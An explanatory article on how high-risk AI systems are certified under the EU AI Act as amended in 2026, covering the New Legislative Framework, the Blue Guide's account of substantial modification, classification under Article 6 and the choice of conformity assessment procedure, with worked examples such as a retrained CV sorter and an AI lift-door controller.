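# Certifying high-risk AI systems in the EU: the Blue Guide, Commission implementing decisions, notified bodies and the NANDO register

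## How EU product law works and where the AI Act fits

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The AI Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems alone, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use in the EU, its provider must show that it meets a list of legal requirements. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements is called conformity assessment, which the provider sometimes carries out alone and sometimes with an independent certifier.

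The EU's procedure for certifying high-risk AI systems and most of its vocabulary come from product-safety law, the rules for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and pressure vessels. Since 2008 those rules have shared a pattern, the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists thirty laws that follow the pattern or build on it, including the AI Act, the ecodesign regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act.

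### From legal requirement to CE marking

A law of this kind sets only essential requirements, which state in general terms the results a product must achieve. The EU's lifts directive, for instance, requires devices that keep the car from falling freely if the power or a component fails. The details of how to build and test such devices are left to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but if its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

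Then someone has to check the product against the requirements. For many products the maker may do this alone. For more hazardous ones the law usually requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the task by a member state and listed in NANDO, the Commission's public register. Once the assessment is complete, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product, and may sell it throughout the EU.

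No authority awards the CE marking, though people often take it for a seal of approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), which sets out the marking's general principles, only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it, and only to products for which a specific EU law provides for it. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and the manufacturer is responsible for it even where a notified body has done the checking. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the CE marking as the provider's indication that the system conforms to the high-risk requirements and to any other EU law that calls for the marking. Because software has no casing to print on, Article 48 provides for a digital marking, which people must be able to reach easily through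 the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means.

Public authorities mostly act once a product is on the market. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products and can make a company correct, withdraw or recall them. Because the system relies on the maker's responsibility and later checks instead of prior approval, much depends on how many checks authorities carry out, and they carry out few. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission considers market surveillance "insufficient". Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024, as the number of small parcels grew. These figures concern physical goods, and software delivered over a network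 does not pass through customs, so they are only a rough guide to how closely authorities will watch AI.

### The two acts of 2008

On 9 July 2008, Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, adopted the framework's two founding acts, which have quite different functions.

Regulation 765/2008 applies directly and mainly covers accreditation, in which a national accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent for a given task. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), all four of whom work for the German accreditation body, describe the resulting system in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Private organisations check products, and a single accreditation body in each country, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors those organisations. The regulation also covered market surveillance until lawmakers moved that subject into Regulation (EU) 2019/1020,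 which the Commission counts as the framework's third component.

*Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), by contrast, is a template for lawmakers. It offers model provisions for future product laws: definitions, general duties for companies in the supply chain, criteria for notified bodies, and eight assessment procedures for lawmakers to choose from, called modules and lettered A to H. A manufacturer has to follow a module only once a law on its kind of product has adopted it. Lawmakers may also depart from the template, which, according to its recitals, cannot legally bind them. The two medical device regulations, for example, have their own assessment procedures.

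This difference matters when the rules change, which may happen soon. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled a revision of the framework for the third quarter, as part of a package called the European product act. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a change to Regulation 765/2008 would take effect directly, whereas new modules would have no effect until lawmakers wrote them into the individual product laws, possibly with further adjustments.

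The revision follows a 2022 evaluation in which the European Commission judged the framework effective and efficient, but named the relevance of certain elements as its main weakness, with digitalisation and complex value chains among the challenges. According to Ashton, one underlying problem is that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. The Commission's concern was with goods that are later repaired or recycled, but the problem is at least as serious for AI. A lift stays much the same in the months after its assessment, while a provider can replace the model behind a hosted service overnight. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". The Act partly makes up for this with duties that continue after the sale, such as monitoring the system in use.

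Jacobs and colleagues trace the choice to put AI into this framework to the Commission's early white paper on AI. AI was going to end up inside products that already had to pass an assessment, and the Commission wanted to avoid a second, parallel one. Because the AI Act and most of the older product laws come from the same template, the Act's requirements can fit into those laws' procedures.

### Two kinds of high-risk system

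One kind of high-risk AI system is either a regulated product itself or a safety component of one. The product must be covered by a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act, and that law must require a third-party assessment of the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

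Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. Section A includes medical devices, toys and lifts, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply to them directly. Section B includes vehicles and, since the amendment, machinery, and the requirements apply to them through the products' own laws.

The other kind of system is high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is a standard example. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

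A surgical robot fits the traditional logic of product safety because it can injure a patient by cutting in the wrong place. A CV sorter can instead shut people out of work unfairly, a harm to fundamental rights that lift inspectors have never had to measure. The AI Act therefore applies a procedure with a long record on physical hazards to a different kind of harm, and experience with lifts and toys is weak evidence that it will work there.

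### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Both kinds of system face the same core requirements. In the amendment's recitals the European Union named the risks behind them: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders, and a lack of transparency. The requirements take up Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act:

- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process for the system's whole life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and acting on them.
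- Article 10: the data for training, validating and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine it for bias.
- Article 11: the provider must write technical documentation, before the system goes on the market, that lets authorities and notified bodies judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12: the system must automatically log events, so that people can trace how it operated.
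- Article 13: the system must come with instructions for use and be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs, which includes disregarding its output or stopping it.
- Article 15: the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep to it throughout its life.

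None of these articles sets a minimum level of performance. Article 15, for example, does not state how accurate a CV sorter has to be or how to measure its accuracy. The lifts directive is also general, but lift makers can find the details in established standards. AI providers have much less to draw on and have to look for the details in documents that differ widely in legal force.

### Which documents bind

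| Instrument | Who adopts it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Parliament and Council | Yes, in full and directly in every member state | The AI Act and its 2026 amendment |
| Delegated act | Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council | Yes, within the limits of the parent law | Changes to the codes that describe which AI systems a notified body may assess |
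| Implementing act or decision | Commission, usually with a committee of member state representatives | Yes, though a decision with named addressees binds only them | Rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision |
| Commission notice or guidelines | Commission | No | The Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules |

A regulation ranks highest, and no Commission act may contradict it. Delegated and implementing acts both rank below it, and EU law sets no formal order between the two. The table lists delegated acts second because, unlike implementing acts, they can supplement a law or change its non-essential parts. For that reason, Parliament and the Council have more control over them. Under the amended AI Act, either institution can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, can have that period extended by another three months, and can revoke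 the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt a delegated act specifying where a product law in Section A of Annex I protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the overlapping AI Act duties can be reduced.

An implementing act only carries out a law, and Parliament and the Council cannot veto it. The Commission has used implementing decisions to publish the references of harmonised standards since December 2018, according to IPQ, Portugal's quality institute. The standards remain voluntary after their references are published. Despite the shared name, these decisions are a different kind of act from Decision 768/2008/EC, which Parliament and the Council adopted themselves.

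The original AI Act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for the provider's plan for monitoring a system after sale. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must still monitor their systems, but they have more freedom in how they plan for it.

### When the requirements apply

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as the CV sorter, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as the surgical robot. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The provisions on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

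The European Union explained in the recitals that it made the delay mainly because standards and other technical guidance were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the system and designate certifiers. It reasoned that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on providers' quality management systems, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Providers may meet the requirements without the standards, but each must then work out what "appropriate" accuracy is and defend its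 answer.

The provisional deal of 7 May 2026 set new, fixed dates (Council of the EU, *timeline simplification omnibus packages*), so the rules will apply on those dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

A provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep supplying the same type and model without a new certificate until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The terms "unit", "type" and "model" come from manufacturing, where a design stays the same between production runs. For a CV sorter that its provider updates every few weeks, the exemption could last for years or end with the next release, depending on which updates count as significant.

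## What the Blue Guide settles for AI providers

Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant design change to a system already on the market as a "substantial modification", a concept that EU product law used long before anyone applied it to AI. The European Commission's handbook, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), gives the fullest official account of the concept. It also explains other terms that most product laws share, including those that establish when a product reaches the market and who counts as its manufacturer. AI providers need to understand these terms early, because they determine who has to assess a system, when, and how often.

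### What weight the Guide carries

The Commission published the first edition of the Blue Guide in 2000, according to the trade magazine In Compliance, and the latest known edition on 29 June 2022. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists online trade and the regulation of software updates among the reasons for the 2022 revision.

The Commission says at the start of the Guide that only the product laws have legal force and that only the Court of Justice can interpret them bindingly. It also reserves the right to argue in court for a reading that differs from the Guide's. A provider that follows the Guide therefore does not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

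In *Chemische Fabrik Kreussler* (2012), a case about whether a mouthwash was a medicine or a cosmetic, the Court of Justice held that a Commission guidance document was not legally binding but could help courts interpret EU law and apply it uniformly. The ruling concerned a different document, but its reasoning fits the Blue Guide well. A court may use the Guide to interpret a law, but may ignore it where the law's wording conflicts with it.

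Some lawyers think the Commission takes advantage of this position. The law firm Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide* argues that companies learn little where the Guide merely repeats the law, and that the Commission is legislating under the name of interpretation where it stretches legal definitions beyond their wording. The second complaint is more serious for AI, because a provider who relies on a generous reading in the Guide risks having a court reject it. The Guide still matters a great deal in practice, since market surveillance authorities and certifiers use it, and a provider who departs from it should expect to explain why.

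The Guide enters AI law through two documents, neither of which makes it binding. The first is Recital 46 of the AI Act, reproduced in full in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, which cites the 2022 edition as clarifying the New Legislative Framework. Recitals help people interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The second is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, put out for consultation in May 2026. In it, the Commission tells readers to use the guidelines together with the Blue Guide and says it has not repeated general points the Guide already covers. The Commission wrote the 2022 edition when the AI Act was still a proposal, so AI providers have to apply its explanations to a final text that the Guide's drafters did not have.

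### When a system reaches the market

A product has to meet the rules in force on the day a company places it on the market, so the duties that apply can depend on that date. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a company makes a product available when it supplies the product for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether for money or free of charge. Placing on the market is the first such supply. A provider that gives away its CV sorter to win customers has therefore placed it on the market. Article 3 of the AI Act uses nearly the same definitions.

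The Guide applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual item, not to the product type. If the rules change after a lift maker has sold a hundred identical lifts, the next one must meet the new rules unless the law grants a transition period. Under the Guide, placing on the market also requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product. Handing over a prototype for testing does not count, although the AI Act sets separate conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world.

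According to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary, the Guide's main criterion for whether an online offer falls under EU rules is whether the seller targets end users in the EU. The AI Act goes further and covers providers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. The Act therefore applies to a company in Boston that ranks applicants for an employer in Dublin, even if the company has no European customers for its software.

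A system can be put into service without being sold. In the AI Act, putting into service means supplying a system directly to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose in the EU. A bank that builds a CV sorter and uses it only on its own applicants has put a high-risk system into service and has the duties of a provider.

### What the system is for and which laws apply

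Much of a conformity assessment depends on the intended purpose, since a test can only show that a system works for some stated use. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that the provider determines this purpose through the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and the promotional or sales material. A provider cannot describe a tool as an interview scheduler in the manual and then promise customers in a sales presentation that it will pick the best candidates.

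Under the Guide, manufacturers must also allow for use that departs from the manual if they can reasonably foresee it from lawful and predictable behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, the design and instructions of a tool meant for professionals have to take into account that amateurs may use it. The AI Act has a similar concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which extends to a system's interactions with other AI systems. For the CV sorter, an obvious case is a busy recruiter who reads only the top ten applications although the instructions call for a review of all of them. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such behaviour.

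A single product can also fall under several laws, because each law addresses different risks. The general rule in recital 46 is that a company may sell a product or put it into service only if the product complies with all the EU product laws that apply to it. A surgical robot with an AI component must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and passing one assessment does not exempt the maker from the other law's requirements. The recital gives providers flexibility in how they organise this work, to avoid unnecessary cost.

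### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under the Guide, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. A supermarket that sells another company's kettle under its own brand is legally the manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act applies the same principle to high-risk AI systems. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that puts its own name or trademark on a system already on the market becomes its provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently.

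Article 25 lists two other ways of becoming a provider: making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, and changing the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the documentation and testing this involves.

A new provider of this kind usually lacks the information it needs. A company that rebrands a CV sorter cannot find the training data by inspecting the product, as it could the parts of a kettle. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. That duty does not apply where the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that adapts a chatbot for a high-risk use despite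 such a statement still takes on a provider's legal duties, but has no right under this article to the information needed to fulfil them.

### When a change makes a new product

A manufacturer is responsible for the product it placed on the market. Anyone who later alters that product substantially has in law made a new one and, according to CMS, must meet the same requirements as an original manufacturer, including preparing technical documentation, signing a declaration of conformity and affixing the CE marking. Ordinary maintenance mostly falls outside these rules.

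For physical products, the Guide's criteria are whether a change alters the original performance, purpose or type, and whether it brings a new hazard or a higher risk. The 2022 edition extended this approach to software. The law firm Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) reports that a manufacturer must foresee its product's software risks from the start, including safety-related cyber risks and risks from a lost connection, and that a three-point test applies to later updates.

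Under that test, an update is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions. It must change the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. Finally, someone must make the updated product available or, where the relevant law covers this, put it into service.

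The AI Act's own definition in Article 3(23) prevails for high-risk AI systems. Under it, a substantial modification is a change after the system has reached the market or gone into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. The two tests compare as follows:

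| Question | Blue Guide, for software updates | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the provider have foreseen the change? | In the initial risk assessment | In the initial conformity assessment |
| What effect makes an unforeseen change substantial? | A different hazard or a higher risk | An effect on compliance, or a new intended purpose |
| Does the test depend on renewed supply? | Yes, someone must make the product available or put it into service | No, the rule also covers a system that stays with its current deployer |

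The AI Act is stricter in two respects. A new intended purpose is a substantial modification even if the risk has not increased, and an update can be one even if no new customer receives it. But under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to be detailed and to cover the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

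### A hiring tool retrained after sale

Suppose a provider sells a CV sorter that ranks applicants for office jobs. Before the first sale, the provider states in the technical documentation that it will retrain the ranking model every three months on recent applications, keeping the same architecture, inputs and types of job. It also describes a test on 10,000 applications that recruiters have already judged. A new version must shortlist at least 85% of the applicants the recruiters considered suitable, and it must shortlist suitable women at no less than 0.9 times the rate of suitable men. The provider will not release a version that fails. The provider chose these limits itself, as the Act does not set them.

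At the first retraining, the new version shortlists 88% of suitable applicants, and the ratio for women is 0.94. The provider can release it without a new conformity assessment, since the original one covered the change and its limits. Article 3(23) excludes every change that the provider planned in the initial assessment from the definition of a substantial modification, whether or not the system learns by itself. The provider can therefore rely on that article even if the concession in Article 43(4) doesn't apply. The concession might not apply because recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, and here engineers retrain the model on a schedule.

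The provider's plan has to describe future changes to the model in enough detail that someone reading the original file could tell which later versions the plan covers. A sentence reserving the right to "improve the model from time to time" would be too vague to predetermine any change.

A year later, the provider wants the tool to find people who will do well in the job, so it retrains the model on records of which past recruits their employers promoted. The original documentation mentions neither such data nor such a goal. The new version still shortlists 88% of suitable applicants, but the ratio for women drops to 0.72 because the employers in the records had mostly promoted men. The change is a substantial modification because the provider did not plan it in the original documentation and it affects compliance with at least the requirements on risk management and on bias in the data.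 The provider must correct the problem and complete a new assessment before release.

The harder case arises if the provider then reweights the data and the ratio returns to 0.94. Under the Guide's test the update would probably not be substantial, because the risk is no higher than before. Under the AI Act the answer depends on what "affect" compliance means. If it means "worsen", the provider may go ahead without a new assessment. If it covers any change that makes the old evidence unreliable, a new assessment is necessary, because the first one tested a model that had learned to predict something else. A cautious provider would reassess the system, because Recital 128 supports the broader reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example.

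If a customer had retrained the tool on its own promotion records, Article 25 would make that customer the provider of the modified system. Fixing a broken button would not require a new assessment, even if the fix was unplanned, because it changes neither the system's compliance nor its purpose.

### Where the guidance fits AI badly

The Guide's account of placing on the market assumes that a product is transferred, but a hosted CV sorter stays on the provider's servers and its customers receive only a login. The AI Act addresses the basic problem by defining supply broadly enough to include use, and the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that a system supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk. The rule that each item must comply on the day it is placed on the market is harder to apply to hosted software than to products such as lifts, which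 can be counted individually. If a thousand employers use one running copy, it is not obvious whether the provider has placed one product on the market or a thousand, or whether a customer who signs up after the rules change receives a new one.

Continuous learning creates a different difficulty because the Guide's test compares the product before and after an identifiable change. A system that adjusts itself with every batch of applications has no clear "after", and adjustments that each look unimportant can add up to a large change. Comparing each version with the one the provider originally assessed, rather than with the previous version, would reveal the cumulative change. This is a good reason to write fixed limits into the plan.

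A system can also get worse without being modified. If a new group of applicants begins to write CVs in an unfamiliar format, the model may rank them badly. Neither test applies because no one has changed the system, so the provider has to discover the decline by monitoring the system in use. The Commission's draft guidelines list "performance instability or drift" among the ways an AI system can fail or malfunction. This kind of failure triggers other duties, such as corrective action, but does not automatically require a new conformity assessment.

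The Blue Guide is least suited to harm to fundamental rights. Its test for software updates, whether the hazard or the level of risk has changed, works well for a machine that might injure someone. A better lift brake normally makes all passengers safer, but a retrained CV sorter can become more accurate overall and less accurate for applicants over 55, so the risk falls for most people and rises for some. The Guide offers no way to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. The AI Act's test of compliance helps somewhat, since Article 10 requires providers to look for bias, but the Act sets no general limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. Such differences matter because, according to recital 57, hiring systems may perpetuate historical discrimination against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities and people of certain ethnic origins.

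A provider can reduce this uncertainty by stating in its original assessment which groups it will test and the largest difference it will accept. Later disputes will then be about a written limit rather than the meaning of "risk". Whether that limit is fair has to be decided in the assessment, because rules about modifications cannot settle it.

### The planned revision

The planned European Product Act would revise the framework that the Blue Guide explains. CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* reports that the Commission opened two consultations on 12 November 2025, one on the framework and one on market surveillance. According to a May 2026 note from the Council of the EU, the act should combine both subjects, and a separate revised regulation should cover standardisation.

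Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, reported that the news service MLex had seen a draft by September 2026 and that the Commission planned to release the proposal on 6 October. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Commission kept to that date or postponed the release. Either way, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on the text before it became law.

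The reported contents mostly concern physical goods. Kroet describes a fee on products entering the EU and new digital tools to help customs officers find illegal imports. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), published the same day, also mentions centralised enforcement and liability for online marketplaces.

The digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's details, is one of two parts of the debate that matter more for AI. Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025) reports that the Commission wants to make the passport the main tool for sharing product information. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) expects it to hold mandatory information for conformity assessment and market surveillance. For a surgical robot, this could put the evidence on hardware and software in one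 place. The benefit for stand-alone software is less clear, since the AI Act already provides an EU database for most Annex III systems.

The other is enforcement. *TÜV-Verband will Produktsicherheit in der EU vereinheitlichen* (Hesse, 2026) describes a proposal from the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies for an EU Product Compliance Agency. The association argues that member states apply, monitor and enforce the same product rules very differently. Its members sell testing and certification, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but the complaint is relevant to AI. The authorities in Dublin and Warsaw could easily interpret a term as open as "affect compliance" differently.

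None of the reported measures would change the rule on when a provider must reassess a retrained AI system. That rule is in Articles 3(23) and 43(4) of the AI Act, and only an amendment to the Act can alter it. A new edition of the Blue Guide could settle some of the open questions about hosted services, and the Commission could issue one without a vote in Parliament. The latest known edition dates from 2022, and the Commission was still citing it in May 2026. The guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write would help more directly. They would be no more binding than the Guide, but the Commission would be writing them specifically for AI.

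## Choosing the conformity assessment procedure

Article 43 of the AI Act determines which conformity assessment procedure a provider must follow, mainly according to why the system is high-risk. The provider of a CV sorter, which falls under Annex III, carries out the assessment itself, but the maker of a surgical robot, which is a regulated product, needs a notified body. A provider therefore has to classify its system under Article 6 before looking up the procedure in Article 43.

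### The questions in order

Since the 2026 amendment, the two articles lead a provider through up to seven questions:

1. Does a product law in Annex I cover the system, or the product it belongs to? If not, go to question 5.
2. Is the system itself the product, or a safety component of it? If it is neither, go to question 5.
3. Must the product undergo a third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety? If not, go to question 5.
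4. Is the product law in Section A or Section B of Annex I? Under Section A, the provider follows that law's own procedure, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Under Section B, the provider follows the product law alone. In both cases the search ends here.
5. Does the system's intended purpose appear in Annex III? If not, the system is not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act.
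6. Does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply? If so, the provider writes down its reasons and registers the system in the EU database, but needs no conformity assessment.
7. Does the use fall under point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics? If it falls under points 2 to 8 instead, the provider must use internal control, the procedure it carries out alone under Annex VI. A biometric provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

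Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost all of the AI Act, including Article 43. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no procedure yet checks these products against the Act's requirements, because those requirements must first be added to each product law.

The order of the questions matters when a system is high-risk on both grounds, because the amended Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the procedure in the Section A law. For example, software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first can be a medical device and also appears in Annex III. Under Annex III alone, its provider would use internal control, but the Section A procedure for such a device normally requires a notified body. The amendment sets no separate starting date for these systems, so a cautious provider will plan for December 2027, when the Annex III rules begin, rather than August 2028.

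This rule may be worded too broadly. It applies to any high-risk system that a Section A law covers, whether or not that law requires third-party assessment. A face-recognition camera with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and the EU's Radio Equipment Directive lets makers assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Read literally, the rule could move the camera from the biometric procedure to one without an outside certifier. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, since biometrics is the only area of Annex III for which they required outside certification. A provider that relied on the literal wording would be taking a considerable risk.

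The answers to questions 5 and 6 depend heavily on how the provider presents the system. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that a provider who markets a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes high-risk uses.

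The exemptions cover systems that do not materially influence a decision. These include systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, spot departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare material for a later assessment. None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. The provider itself judges whether its system qualifies, and authorities see its reasoning only if they ask.

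### What counts as a safety component

The amendment changed question 2 the most. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in recital 7 that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

The definition has always covered components that either fulfil a safety function or would cause danger if they failed. The amendment tied the safety function to the component's intended purpose, as the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do, and did not change the failure test.

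A provider has considerable control over the result of the purpose test because it writes the instructions and sales material. It has much less control over the failure test, which relies on the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The system is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, even though saving gas is not a safety function. An AI system that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, since the worst a fault could cause is a cold home or a higher bill.

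Two new paragraphs of Article 6 put this distinction into law. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) removes that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore cannot rely on the exclusion without analysing what would happen if the system failed.

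That analysis has to cover more than a complete breakdown. The draft guidelines also count false alarms, missed detections and late responses as failures. But a theoretical possibility of failure is not enough, and neither is a failure that causes only financial or reputational harm.

The general definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". For example, an AI system that tunes a yacht's engine for fuel economy could at worst ruin the engine without hurting anyone. Article 6(1a) seems to exclude this system, while the general definition seems to include it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly resolve the conflict.

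The third new paragraph, Article 6(1c), concerns question 3. If a product needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, that assessment does not count towards classifying its AI as high-risk. Lawmakers had radio equipment in mind and named the use of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples.

### Five systems put through the questions

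No law in Annex I covers recruitment software, so the provider of a CV-screening tool turns to Annex III, which lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. A program that only converted CVs to a common format could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but according to Bollard and colleagues, the Commission does not expect a system that ranks its inputs to qualify. A tool that scores applicants on their personal data usually also profiles them, which rules out every exemption. The provider must therefore use internal control, even if no harmonised standard exists. It can hire an outside auditor for reassurance, but it must still carry out its own assessment.

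A security company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification because it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces with a database. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner falls outside the category because it only verifies one person's claimed identity.

The procedure for the stadium software depends on standards, most of which are still unfinished. For now, the security company would therefore need a notified body, whereas the maker of the CV tool still assesses its system alone despite the missing standards. If the security company also developed the general-purpose AI model on which its software runs, it must apply to the Commission, which then has a notified body do the assessment. Separate rules apply where police, immigration or asylum authorities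 use such a system.

A program that looks for tumours in lung scans is itself a medical device, so its provider can skip the safety component test. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Diagnostic software belongs in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess a class III device, and because the regulation is in Section A, the provider follows the medical device procedure.

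The provider still has a choice within that procedure. In the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, a class III device can undergo either an assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation, or an examination of the product type followed by verification of the products. Both routes require a notified body, even if the provider applies harmonised standards.

Suppose an AI system controls when a lift's doors close and detects whether something is in the way. The European Commission uses this example to illustrate the failure test. The system is a safety component because a malfunction could injure a passenger, even if the provider intends only to make the lift run efficiently. The lift itself also needs a third-party assessment, so the AI system is high-risk, and its provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the lifts directive.

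The Lifts Directive has its own list of safety components, such as devices that stop a falling lift car. According to the Commission, this list affects the procedure but not classification under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues count three possible procedures for a component on the list and eight for a complete lift, all involving a notified body. A door controller that is not on the list is assessed as part of the lift.

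A wireless baby monitor uses AI to warn parents when a child climbs out of the cot. The AI system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, the maker may assess health and safety itself. It may also assess the monitor's use of radio spectrum itself, but only if it has applied harmonised standards, and no standard covers this monitor's new transmission method. The maker therefore needs a notified body, but only because of how the monitor uses spectrum.

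Under the original text of Article 6, that could have been enough to make the AI system high-risk. Article 6(1c) now prevents this, and Annex III does not list baby monitors, so the system needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act. This conclusion would be less certain if the radio signals could disturb something like a pacemaker, because the exclusion does not cover interference that affects health and safety.

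The baby monitor's AI performs a safety task, yet no one has to test it against the AI Act's requirements, because the product law classes this kind of device as safe enough for its maker to assess. Jacobs and colleagues object that Article 6(1) adopts the risk classes of product laws that mostly predate the AI Act, and so ignores the possibility that AI makes a formerly low-risk product more dangerous. Recital 64 of the Act acknowledges that AI can bring risks those laws do not address, but the classification rule does not account for them.

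### When standards can replace the third party

Some product laws require a notified body only when the maker has not applied harmonised standards. For example, the maker of a ride-on toy car that uses AI to brake before an obstacle may assess the car itself if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant toy safety requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes AI high-risk only where the product "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment", and lawyers have disagreed about whether the toy car meets this condition.

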